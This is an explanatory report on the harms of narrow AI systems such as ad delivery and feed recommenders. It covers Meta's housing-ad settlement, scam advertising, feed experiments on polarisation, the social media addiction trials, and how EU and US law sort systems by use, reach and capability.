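In June 2022 Meta settled a US government lawsuit that accused it of discrimination in housing ads. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, this was the department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Meta's ad delivery broke the law. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, which the department describes as the maximum under the act at the time. It also agreed to build a new system, the Variance Reduction System, to deliver housing ads more equally.

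The system starts with the advertiser's target audience and works out what share of all the ads shown to that audience in the past 30 days went to each sex or racial group. It then compares those shares with the shares for the new ad:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of all ad views − share of this ad's views|

If men and women in the audience normally each receive half of all ad views, but men receive 90% of the views of a lumber ad, the variance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. This means 40% of the ad's views would have to move from men to women to match the usual split. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the ad's bid for particular users, which changes its chance of winning the auction for them. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles but estimates their race from surname and postcode. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement required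 91.7% to have a variance of no more than 10% by sex, and 81% to meet the same limit by estimated race.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, carried out the first independent test of the system on real ads. They ran each ad twice, once with the housing label that switches the system on and once without it. They used ads for other things, such as golf, a hair product and universities, because omitting the label from a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex, and spent $20 on each ad.

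The system worked by the settlement's measure. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system, and using it brought the variance below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests even without the system.

But the corrected ads reached about 10% fewer people on average, and cost about 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both of the groups being compared saw less of it, so the system made delivery more equal partly by showing the ad to fewer people. This was avoidable, because when the team split an ad's budget between groups instead, the ad reached more people in every group than with Meta's system, at a lower cost.

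Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement. It counts views rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equally delivered to men and women. It also gives every ad the same weight, however many people see it. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, which the team used because Meta publishes data on them, the most-viewed 19% received almost 79% of the views. Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, although the team had no evidence that it does so.

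Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. The team tested this by giving the hair-product ad different labels.

| Label on the ad | Share of the audience that was Black |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated target was 42%, so the system made much less difference where no agreement required it to. The test was small, with one ad and three audiences, but the gap was consistent.

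Newer work has mostly broadened the subject rather than changed the conclusion. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) examines gaps between men and women in who sees political ads on Facebook and Instagram. Because it observes campaigns instead of running controlled tests, it can't establish whether the algorithm caused those gaps. *Into the Unknown* (2026) deals with platforms' frequent lack of data on users' demographics, a practical obstacle to any correction.

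### Scam advertisements

Ad delivery can also expose people to scams. In a Reuters investigation based on several years of internal Meta documents, Horwitz (2025) reported that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The company also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. That is about four for each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who use Meta's apps daily.

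The documents suggest that Meta tolerated some of this advertising for revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud. The company also capped the revenue it would give up to act against suspicious ads at 0.15% of the total, or about $135 million. According to the same article, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from ads it considered a higher legal risk, about 26 times the cap.

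Meta charged advertisers more for their ads if they looked suspicious but fell below the 95% threshold, which PPC Land calls a "penalty bid" programme. Suspected scammers have to bid more to win the same auction, so they should win fewer auctions. But Meta earns more from each of their ads that still gets through, which gives it less reason to remove them.

Reuters also reported that someone who clicks on a scam ad is likely to see more of them, because the personalisation system treats a click as a sign of interest. An engineer could therefore build a model that predicts clicks very well and also directs scams to the people most likely to fall for them.

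Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work against fraud. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate ads, but gave no corrected figure. He also denied that the revenue guardrail was a hard limit. Meta said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over the previous 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025.

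These are Meta's own estimates, and no outsider has been able to check them. If Stone is right, the true share of revenue could be well below 10%. Even then, the number of scam ads would probably be large, since an estimate ten times too high would still leave 1.5 billion a day. The number of ads doesn't show how much money people lost, because most people ignore most ads. The closest figure comes from another internal document that Reuters described, in which Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. That estimate covers all activity on the platforms, including private messages, so ad delivery accounts for only part of it.

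### What feeds do to political attitudes

Researchers have also run experiments on feeds, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that ranking affects how people feel about politics, while the largest found almost no change in attitudes.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what kinds of posts engagement ranking selects. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X, and collected posts from two versions of each person's feed, one with Twitter's usual ranking and one with the newest posts from accounts the person followed. The participants rated posts from both without being told which feed each post came from.

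Of the political posts that Twitter's ranking chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the newest-first feed. Users said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about the other side. They were slightly happier with the ranked posts overall but less happy with the political ones, so the ranking wasn't simply giving people the political posts they wanted. The study measured reactions to individual posts, and those reactions may not last.

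*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether hostile posts change people's attitudes. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension, which the researchers could run without X's permission. It used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and up for others, while control groups saw their feeds in the normal order.

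People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect to the average change in such feelings in the United States over roughly three years. The effect on each person is small, and the experiment doesn't show how long it lasts. Because the experiment changed the ranking artificially, it shows that feed order can affect hostility but not how much hostility X's usual ranking causes.

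In 2020 a group of academics worked with Meta on a much larger test, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). They gave randomly chosen users a newest-first feed for three months around the US presidential election. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the newest-first feed spent less time on the platforms and saw different posts, but the team found no significant effect on their hostility to the other party, views on political issues or knowledge of politics.

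The most informative comparison may be *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 active American users to either X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the newest-first feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

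| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | From ranked to newest first | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | From ranked to newest first | 7 weeks | None comparable |
| Gauthier and colleagues | From newest first to ranked | 7 weeks | More conservative on some issues, no change in hostility |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down | 10 days | Hostility changed by about 2 points out of 100 |

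### Why the experiments disagree

These results are compatible. Guess's team only switched ranking off, and when Gauthier's team did the same on X, they found no comparable effect either. The explanation seems to be that the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years would therefore still be influenced by it after switching to a newest-first feed. The Meta experiment can show that switching ranking off for three months changed little, but it can't rule out that ranking had already influenced users before the experiment.

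The choice of comparison feed also affects what a study finds. On Facebook, the newest-first feed contained less uncivil language but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. If incivility and unreliable political news both make people more hostile, reducing one while increasing the other could leave their attitudes roughly unchanged. Piccardi's team changed the position of only one kind of post, which made an effect easier to find.

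The comparison feed, Meta's normal ranked feed, was also unusual. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures around the 2020 election that reduced the amount of unreliable news in this feed. Some participants in the comparison group therefore saw less unreliable news than they usually would have. Guess and colleagues might have found larger differences in an ordinary year, though nobody can now test this.

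The studies also measured different outcomes. A person can become more worried about immigration without coming to dislike the other party more. Gauthier's team found a change in people's priorities but not in their hostility, so a study that measured only hostility would have reported no effect. A short study could also understate or overstate an effect. Ten days may be too short for a habit to form, but a survey taken at the end of that period may record a feeling that would have faded within a month.

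Like A/B tests, these experiments can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and politicians and publishers adapted. Not every effect is a harm, either. People can reasonably disagree about whether a shift towards conservative priorities is bad, but most would consider it harmful if a feed kept people scrolling by making them more hostile.

### Young users and the US trials

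In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first trial from thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction. The plaintiff, Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, said that she had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively from a young age and that this had contributed to depression, suicidal thoughts and a distorted view of her body. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reported that the jury also found that the companies knew their products could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous.

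The companies dispute the verdict. Meta said teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google, which owns YouTube, said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed the same month, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

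The verdict provides little evidence about recommendation itself. A US law known as Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to a feed as the user scrolls. Both features depend on a recommender to supply the next video or post, but the jury considered the design and operation of whole products. It did not decide how much of the harm came from the choice of posts and how much from the way the app presented them.

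The jurors decided only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. Their verdict doesn't show how many other users a feed has harmed, or whether the average teenager would be better off without it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues came closer to testing this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), when they paid a random group of people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left reported slightly better well-being. However, they were all adults, and they had given up the whole platform, including their friends' posts and the notifications.

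The second Los Angeles trial might have tested recommendation more directly. According to The News International's *Snap settles with teens in high-stakes trial over social media addiction*, the two teenage plaintiffs blamed algorithmic feeds, among other features, for compulsive use, depression and eating disorders. But TikTok, YouTube and Meta all settled, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, followed on 2 November 2026, two days before opening statements were due. Settling also meant that executives did not have to testify and internal documents were not made public, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Those documents might have shown what the companies had learned about their feeds from their own experiments.

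In August 2026, Meta also agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers. According to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026), $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, which may eventually produce useful evidence if researchers can compare young people's health before and after. The payment is not proof of harm, because a company may settle to avoid the risk of a larger loss.

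A jury in New Mexico found Meta liable for harm to children, and the penalties there had reached $942 million by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). That case focused on the state's claim that features of Meta's platforms had helped predators exploit children. A New Mexico judge separately ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about their data, but that order has no direct bearing on whether Meta's recommender harms people.

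### Recorded incidents with narrow systems

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that collects reports of harm from AI, covers a wider range of narrow systems. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. By the time Hoffmann (2025) published *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, the database held more than 1,200. Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. She studied more than 200 incidents in depth, identified six ways in which AI leads to harm, and then checked them against a random sample of 200.

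Narrow systems appear in all six groups, although her example for cyberattacks comes from a security experiment and not from actual harm.

| How the harm arises | Example with a narrow system |
|---|---|
| The developer intends it | Online marketplaces allegedly rigged their rankings to favour their own products |
| A user misuses the system | Trolls falsely reported posts so that TikTok's moderation software would remove them |
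| Someone attacks the system | Researchers showed that they could make a Tesla on autopilot steer into oncoming traffic |
| The system fails | An Arkansas program miscalculated the home care of more than 19% of the disabled people it assessed |
| Human checks fail | Reviewers accepted over half of a voice recognition program's cheating alerts, though it had flagged 97% of tests |
| The system works but doesn't suit its setting | Starbucks scheduling software gave staff unpredictable shifts |

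Machine learning errors could be very serious. The British government cancelled thousands of visas after a voice recognition program flagged English-language tests taken by immigrants. An audit found that Amazon's search ranked products that spread false vaccine claims above accurate ones, and that people who interacted with such products saw more of them in their recommendations. Amazon's system was doing its normal job of promoting popular and relevant products.

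Hoffmann doesn't report what share of the incidents involved narrow systems. System failures contributed to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, but that category includes chatbots as well as facial recognition. In another 48, she couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm. She concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. Her examples show clearly that simple systems can do serious damage, but they don't show how strongly harm depends on capability. Measuring that would require sorting the incidents by capability and knowing how widely people used each system.

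Because of the same gap, no one can calculate rates of harm from the database. The database includes at least eleven wrongful arrests caused by faulty facial recognition. To work out how often facial recognition searches lead to a wrongful arrest, researchers would need to know how many searches the police made and how many wrongful arrests journalists missed. One entry can also represent one victim or thousands. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, covered more than 18,000 people.

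The database relies on news reports, so it contains more of whatever attracts attention. Hoffmann notes that it records more misuse of general-purpose models than of specialised systems, but journalists have also written heavily about generative AI. Slow harms are mostly missing. If a feed made a million people slightly lonelier over five years, there would be no single event to record. A recommender team that finds few entries about products like its own therefore can't conclude that those products are safe. CSET acknowledges in its summary of the report that the balance between specialised and general-purpose systems may also change once general-purpose models are more widely used in business and government.

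### Established and disputed harms

Skewed ad delivery is the best-established harm. Several teams have shown it with controlled tests on live systems, and the racial skew shrank when Meta turned on its correction for housing ads. Ad systems also almost certainly deliver fraud on a very large scale, although the exact amount depends on internal estimates that Meta disputes.

Evidence on feeds shows that ranking can expose people to more anger, that the order of posts can slightly change how hostile people feel, and that X's ranking changed some users' opinions in 2023. Researchers still disagree about how long such effects last and whether they increase polarisation across a country. Small effects on individuals could matter a great deal across a platform's many users, but only if they last or many people change in the same direction.

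The largest dispute is over young people's mental health. In Kaley's case, a jury found that harm to one user had been proven, but no study described here has isolated a recommender's effect on teenagers. To do that, a platform would have to change only the ranking, not autoplay or notifications, for a random group of young users and follow their health for months.

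## How do law and policy use the line between narrow and general systems?

European law sorts AI systems by what people use them for, by how many people they reach and, in the newest rules, by how capable the model is. A large platform's video recommender usually falls in the lowest class by use, as minimal-risk, and in the highest by reach, as a possible source of systemic risk. The rules on capability don't cover it.

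The legal label "minimal risk" therefore indicates which duties apply, and it can be assigned without measuring any harm. It may still influence practitioners, since the recommender engineers in Yan's study gave more weight to legal advice than to advice from the fairness team.

### Rules based on use

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. It bans a few practices, such as manipulation that causes significant harm, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Some other systems are subject only to transparency rules, such as the rule that a chatbot's users must know they are talking to a machine. The Act treats the rest as minimal-risk.

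A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage risks, use good data, keep logs and arrange human oversight.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amending law, the Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026.

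The list mostly does not distinguish between narrow and general systems. A filter that rejects job applications is high-risk even though it does only one thing. A chatbot is not high-risk just because it can do thousands of things, but it may become high-risk if a company offers it for one of the listed uses.

Recommender systems are not on the list. In December 2023, after negotiators agreed on the law, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* said that applications such as recommender systems and spam filters would get a "free-pass" because they presented "only minimal or no risk for citizens' rights or safety". The announcement offered no evidence for this. A press release from August 2024, which EUbusiness reprinted, used the same two examples. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024), published the same day,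 used spam filters and video games instead, but this is too small a difference to suggest that the Commission had changed its view.

The *Risk levels* page of the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists personalised product suggestions among the applications that present no particular risks. The page gives the AI Act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That definition does not mention how many people a system affects, so it is better suited to assessing the harm from a single decision than the total harm from many.

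### The exemption for "narrow procedural tasks"

The word "narrow" does matter in one part of the AI Act. As the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out, a system with a listed use escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a "narrow procedural task".
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment.
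- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on this exemption. The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The data law website datenrecht.ch describes the Commission's example of a program that sorts school and university applications by the level of education applied for. The program qualifies because it does not assess the applicants. A program that predicted which applicants would get the best marks would also have only one task, but it would presumably not qualify.

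So "narrow" has a much stricter meaning here than in ordinary technical use. A feed ranker is narrow in the technical sense because it only predicts what each person will do next, but that prediction is not a clerical step.

The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people. The Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, uses the definition of profiling in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which covers the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests or behaviour. Nearly every personalised recommender does that. If a company built one to suggest job candidates to employers, it could not argue that the system was low-risk because its task was limited. Profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk, though. A video feed profiles all its users but needs no exemption, because its use is not on the list.

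The company that provides a system decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, keeps these duties but reduces the information that companies must register. For systems with a listed use, a practitioner's judgment that a product is low-risk can therefore have legal force unless an authority challenges it.

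### The attempt to list recommenders as high-risk

The European Parliament tried to regulate the largest recommender systems more strictly than smaller ones. Deloitte (2023) reported that the text members backed in May 2023 added the recommender systems of very large online platforms to the high-risk list. By June, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), the entry covered the recommenders of very large social media platforms. The entry would have classified these systems partly by their reach, while the rest of the list depends on how a system is used. A small company's recommender would have stayed in the minimal-risk class even if it worked in exactly the same way.

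The final law does not include the entry. *EU's AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that the idea came from Green lawmakers and that negotiators rejected it. They may have done so partly because another EU law already covered the same systems.

Bertuzzi also points out that recommenders might return to the list by accident. One area on the list includes access to self-employment, and the wording is vague enough to raise doubts about whether it covers social media. Many people earn a living from the videos they post, and the ranking largely determines how many viewers they get.

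Advertising systems are even closer to being covered by the list, because the list's entry on recruitment mentions systems that place targeted job advertisements. But classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and a general ad system handles job ads alongside ads for shoes and holidays, so it isn't obvious whether its owner intends it for recruitment.

The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas, and only if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. When deciding, it must consider how widely people are likely to use the system. Feeds have no area of their own, so they would have to fit into an existing one, such as democratic processes. The Commission does not have to review the areas themselves until August 2028.

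The first annual review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), proposed no additions to the high-risk list. Around a fifth of the 547 responses to a public consultation had suggested new uses or areas. Several raised the problem of addictive design. The Commission replied that the Act's bans on manipulation already covered the most harmful cases and that other laws might cover more. It said it would keep watching the issue.

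The same review examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development. About 10% likely belonged to one of the high-risk areas. Many of the incidents not clearly covered by the listed uses involved political disinformation, mostly deepfakes. Like the AI Incident Database, this one relies mainly on news coverage, so it would miss most slow harms. This makes recommenders less likely to meet the review's test, which requires a "demonstrable and comparable risk".

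### Rules based on reach

The other law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The owners of these services must do three things:

- **Assess the risks (Article 34).** At least once a year, they must analyse the systemic risks that come from their service's design and algorithms. These include risks to elections, fundamental rights, children and users' mental health.
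- **Reduce them (Article 35).** Their measures must be reasonable and effective, and can include testing and changing the recommender.
- **Pay for an audit (Article 37).** Independent auditors check every year whether the company has met its duties.

The DSA lists recommender and ad systems among the things companies must examine. It covers them even though each does a single job, because the law addresses aggregate harm across society.

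The Omnibus connects the DSA and the AI Act. When AI is part of a very large platform, the DSA's assessments and audits are the "first point of entry" for examining it, although the Commission can still enforce the AI Act afterwards. The Omnibus also gives the Commission direct power to supervise such AI under the AI Act, citing the platforms' "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms". This contrasts sharply with the 2023 description of recommenders as "minimal or no risk". Both statements can be true if the earlier one described a typical recommender, such as one in a small online shop, but it made no exception for very large platforms.

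Suppose a video app has 60 million monthly users in the EU. Its lawyers would start with the AI Act and ask whether the app's recommender manipulates people in a banned way. If not, they would ask whether it is a safety component of a regulated product or has a use on the high-risk list. The answer to each question is no, so the recommender is minimal-risk and the company needs no exemption.

Under the DSA, the same lawyers would find that the app is well above the threshold of 45 million users. The company would have to study whether the recommender spreads illegal videos or keeps children watching late at night, act on what it found, and let an auditor check its work. If the app had only 2 million users, the company would still have some duties, such as explaining in its terms how the recommender works, but it would not have to assess systemic risks.

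### What the platforms' assessments leave out

A company writes its own risk assessment, so the result partly depends on what its staff consider a risk. The first reports became public in November 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaigners and researchers, analysed them in March 2025. It complained that the companies focused on harmful material posted by users and gave too little attention to risks from the design of their own services, including their recommenders. It also found too little data to judge whether the safeguards worked.

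These critics want tighter regulation, so they are not neutral. But their complaint fits the way many AI researchers and developers think first of what users might do wrong.

The Commission can challenge an assessment it considers too optimistic. It opened a case against TikTok in February 2024. Two years later, it announced a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the law, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It also said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users' wellbeing and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings and can reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

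In May 2024 the Commission opened a similar case about Facebook and Instagram, over concerns that their design might encourage addictive behaviour in children and lead them into "rabbit holes" of similar content. Preliminary findings against Meta in October 2025 dealt instead with how users report illegal content and whether researchers can get data.

The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, so underestimating a recommender's risk can be expensive for the largest platforms.

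### Rules based on capability

A different group of rules applies only to the most powerful general-purpose models. Here the line between narrow and general decides almost everything.

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, defined as those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a term that has a different meaning in the DSA. A model falls into this class if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the online guide Agent Liability EU. The European Commission can also consider other factors, including how many people use the model. It says in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive.

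The developers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks, test their models and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025 to help them comply, lists four risks they must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model, even if its training took more computing power than the guidelines normally treat as a sign of generality. By the same reasoning, a model that only ranks videos would not be general-purpose, so these rules would not cover it, however large it is.

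Recommenders built from language models, such as YouTube's PLUM, are harder to classify as narrow or general because the finished recommender does one job but the model underneath may be general-purpose. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems built on general-purpose models if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system, with some exceptions. The office could therefore oversee a narrow product because it was built on a general-purpose model. This would change who supervises the recommender but would not make its use high-risk.

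California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, draws a similar line. It covers foundation models whose training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A ranker does not meet this definition, even if its training exceeds the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also targets the developers of the largest models.

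In any case, California's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude most of the harm a feed can do. It requires a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through specific routes such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The imaginary video app described earlier seriously hurt a thousand people a day, but in separate incidents, so none of that harm would count.

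California and New York have dealt with feeds separately. In 2024 each state passed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children, meaning feeds that choose posts using data about the user. The laws apply based on the system's use and the user's age, regardless of the model's size. A trade association has challenged California's law in court.

AI companies' own safety policies also concentrate on their most capable models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI that improves itself. It dropped persuasion, which an earlier version had included. By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta and Google also run some of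 the world's largest recommenders, but these policies were not written for those systems.

| System | By use (AI Act) | By reach (DSA) | By capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video ranker, 2 million EU users | Minimal risk | No systemic-risk assessment | Not covered |
| Video ranker, 60 million EU users | Minimal risk | Yearly assessment and audit | Not covered |
| Employer's filter for job applications | High risk | Not covered | Not covered |
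| Very large language model | Depends on the use | Covered only as part of a very large service | Strictest duties |

### How well can companies classify their own systems?

Under the AI Act, companies largely classify their own products, so the law depends on their ability to do so correctly. The best-known test of this is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft law. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear. Most of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

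The study shows that the draft was hard to apply, but it doesn't show how engineers judge their own work. A 2022 appliedAI survey of 113 European AI start-ups came closer to showing this. About a third of them expected their systems to be high-risk, which was also well above the Commission's estimate. These start-ups may have been right, or may have misread a draft that was still changing, but they did not simply assume that their systems were in the lowest class.

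Lawmakers have changed the text since then, but companies have had to wait for guidance on it. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. In its May 2026 review, the Commission said the guidelines were still in preparation. Even the Commission could not classify some of the incidents in that review, because the reports contained too little information.

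Builders of an ordinary video feed can apply the AI Act fairly easily, because recommendation is not on its list of high-risk uses. The Act is harder to apply to systems close to a listed use, such as one that ranks freelancers for clients. Their builders have to decide what the system is for, whether it profiles people and whether it affects someone else's decision. A person who tunes the ranking model may not know whether it affects a client's decision.

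### Does attention to general AI crowd out present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the damage AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or described its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them.

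People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. They were generally more concerned about present harms to begin with.

However, Hoes and Gilardi sampled the public, and the strongest version of the complaint is about institutions. A person can worry about two problems at once, but a parliament has limited time and a company has a limited budget, so attention to one problem can leave less for another. Reading a few headlines is also very different from spending years in a profession that constantly talks about one kind of danger.

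In the same round of talks on the AI Act, negotiators added duties for powerful general-purpose models and left recommenders off the high-risk list. This fits the complaint that worry about general-purpose models crowds out regulation of narrow systems, but negotiators could also have left recommenders out because the DSA, already in force, covered them. To show crowding out, a researcher would need evidence that lawmakers would have regulated recommenders more strictly if nobody had been worried about general-purpose models.

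### For and against rules based on capability

The main reason to regulate capability is that nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. A law based on use works well for a credit score, because the lender knows its purpose. But if a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon, the law has to apply before anyone uses it that way, because no later correction would undo the harm. The Commission's standard of demonstrable risk would be far too slow in such a case.

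Capability rules are also relatively easy to target at specific developers. Developers can estimate how much computing power a model will need before they train it, and only a few companies can afford to exceed the computing thresholds. The rules require nothing of small firms with simple products.

One argument against compute thresholds is that computing power is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models unless lawmakers update it. It can also miss dangerous specialised models, such as the drug discovery model that designed nerve agents. If the aim is to prevent catastrophe, generality is a useful warning sign, but some narrow systems deserve the same scrutiny.

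A deeper objection is that harm depends on how people use a system and who is exposed to it, and nobody can determine either by examining the model alone. Hoffmann's analysis of AI incidents for CSET supports this with many examples of simple systems that did serious damage. A company could test a model thoroughly, find no dangerous abilities, and then use it to decide which disabled people receive care.

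These objections are strongest against a government that relies on capability rules alone. The EU also has rules based on a system's use and reach, which can cover much of what its capability rules miss. The United States has no federal counterpart to the DSA, so whether an American platform studies its recommender's effects at home depends much more on state laws, lawsuits and the company's own choices.

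## How does a low-risk judgment change what teams do?

A low-risk rating changes a team's work most clearly where company rules let low-rated products skip specialist review. Its effect on other work is harder to prove. Many teams that build narrow systems do little to protect them from attack, document few of their risks and rarely monitor them for harm to users. But teams also neglect these tasks because they lack time, tools or someone clearly responsible for them.

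A low risk rating at the start of a project can reduce the work at every step that follows. For example, when a team proposes a new version of a video ranker, someone decides before launch whether specialists should review it and how thoroughly testers should look for problems. Developers also record its known risks and protect it from attack. After launch, engineers monitor it and support staff answer complaints.

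### Sorting products by risk

Large companies change their products far more often than specialists can review them. Many therefore use triage, sorting proposals by expected risk and spending the most time on the riskiest. Typically, the product team fills in a form about what the product does, what data it uses and who will use it. A product rated low-risk may need only a standard checklist, while one rated high-risk may need approval from lawyers and a hazard analysis, a structured procedure for finding how a system could cause harm before it does.

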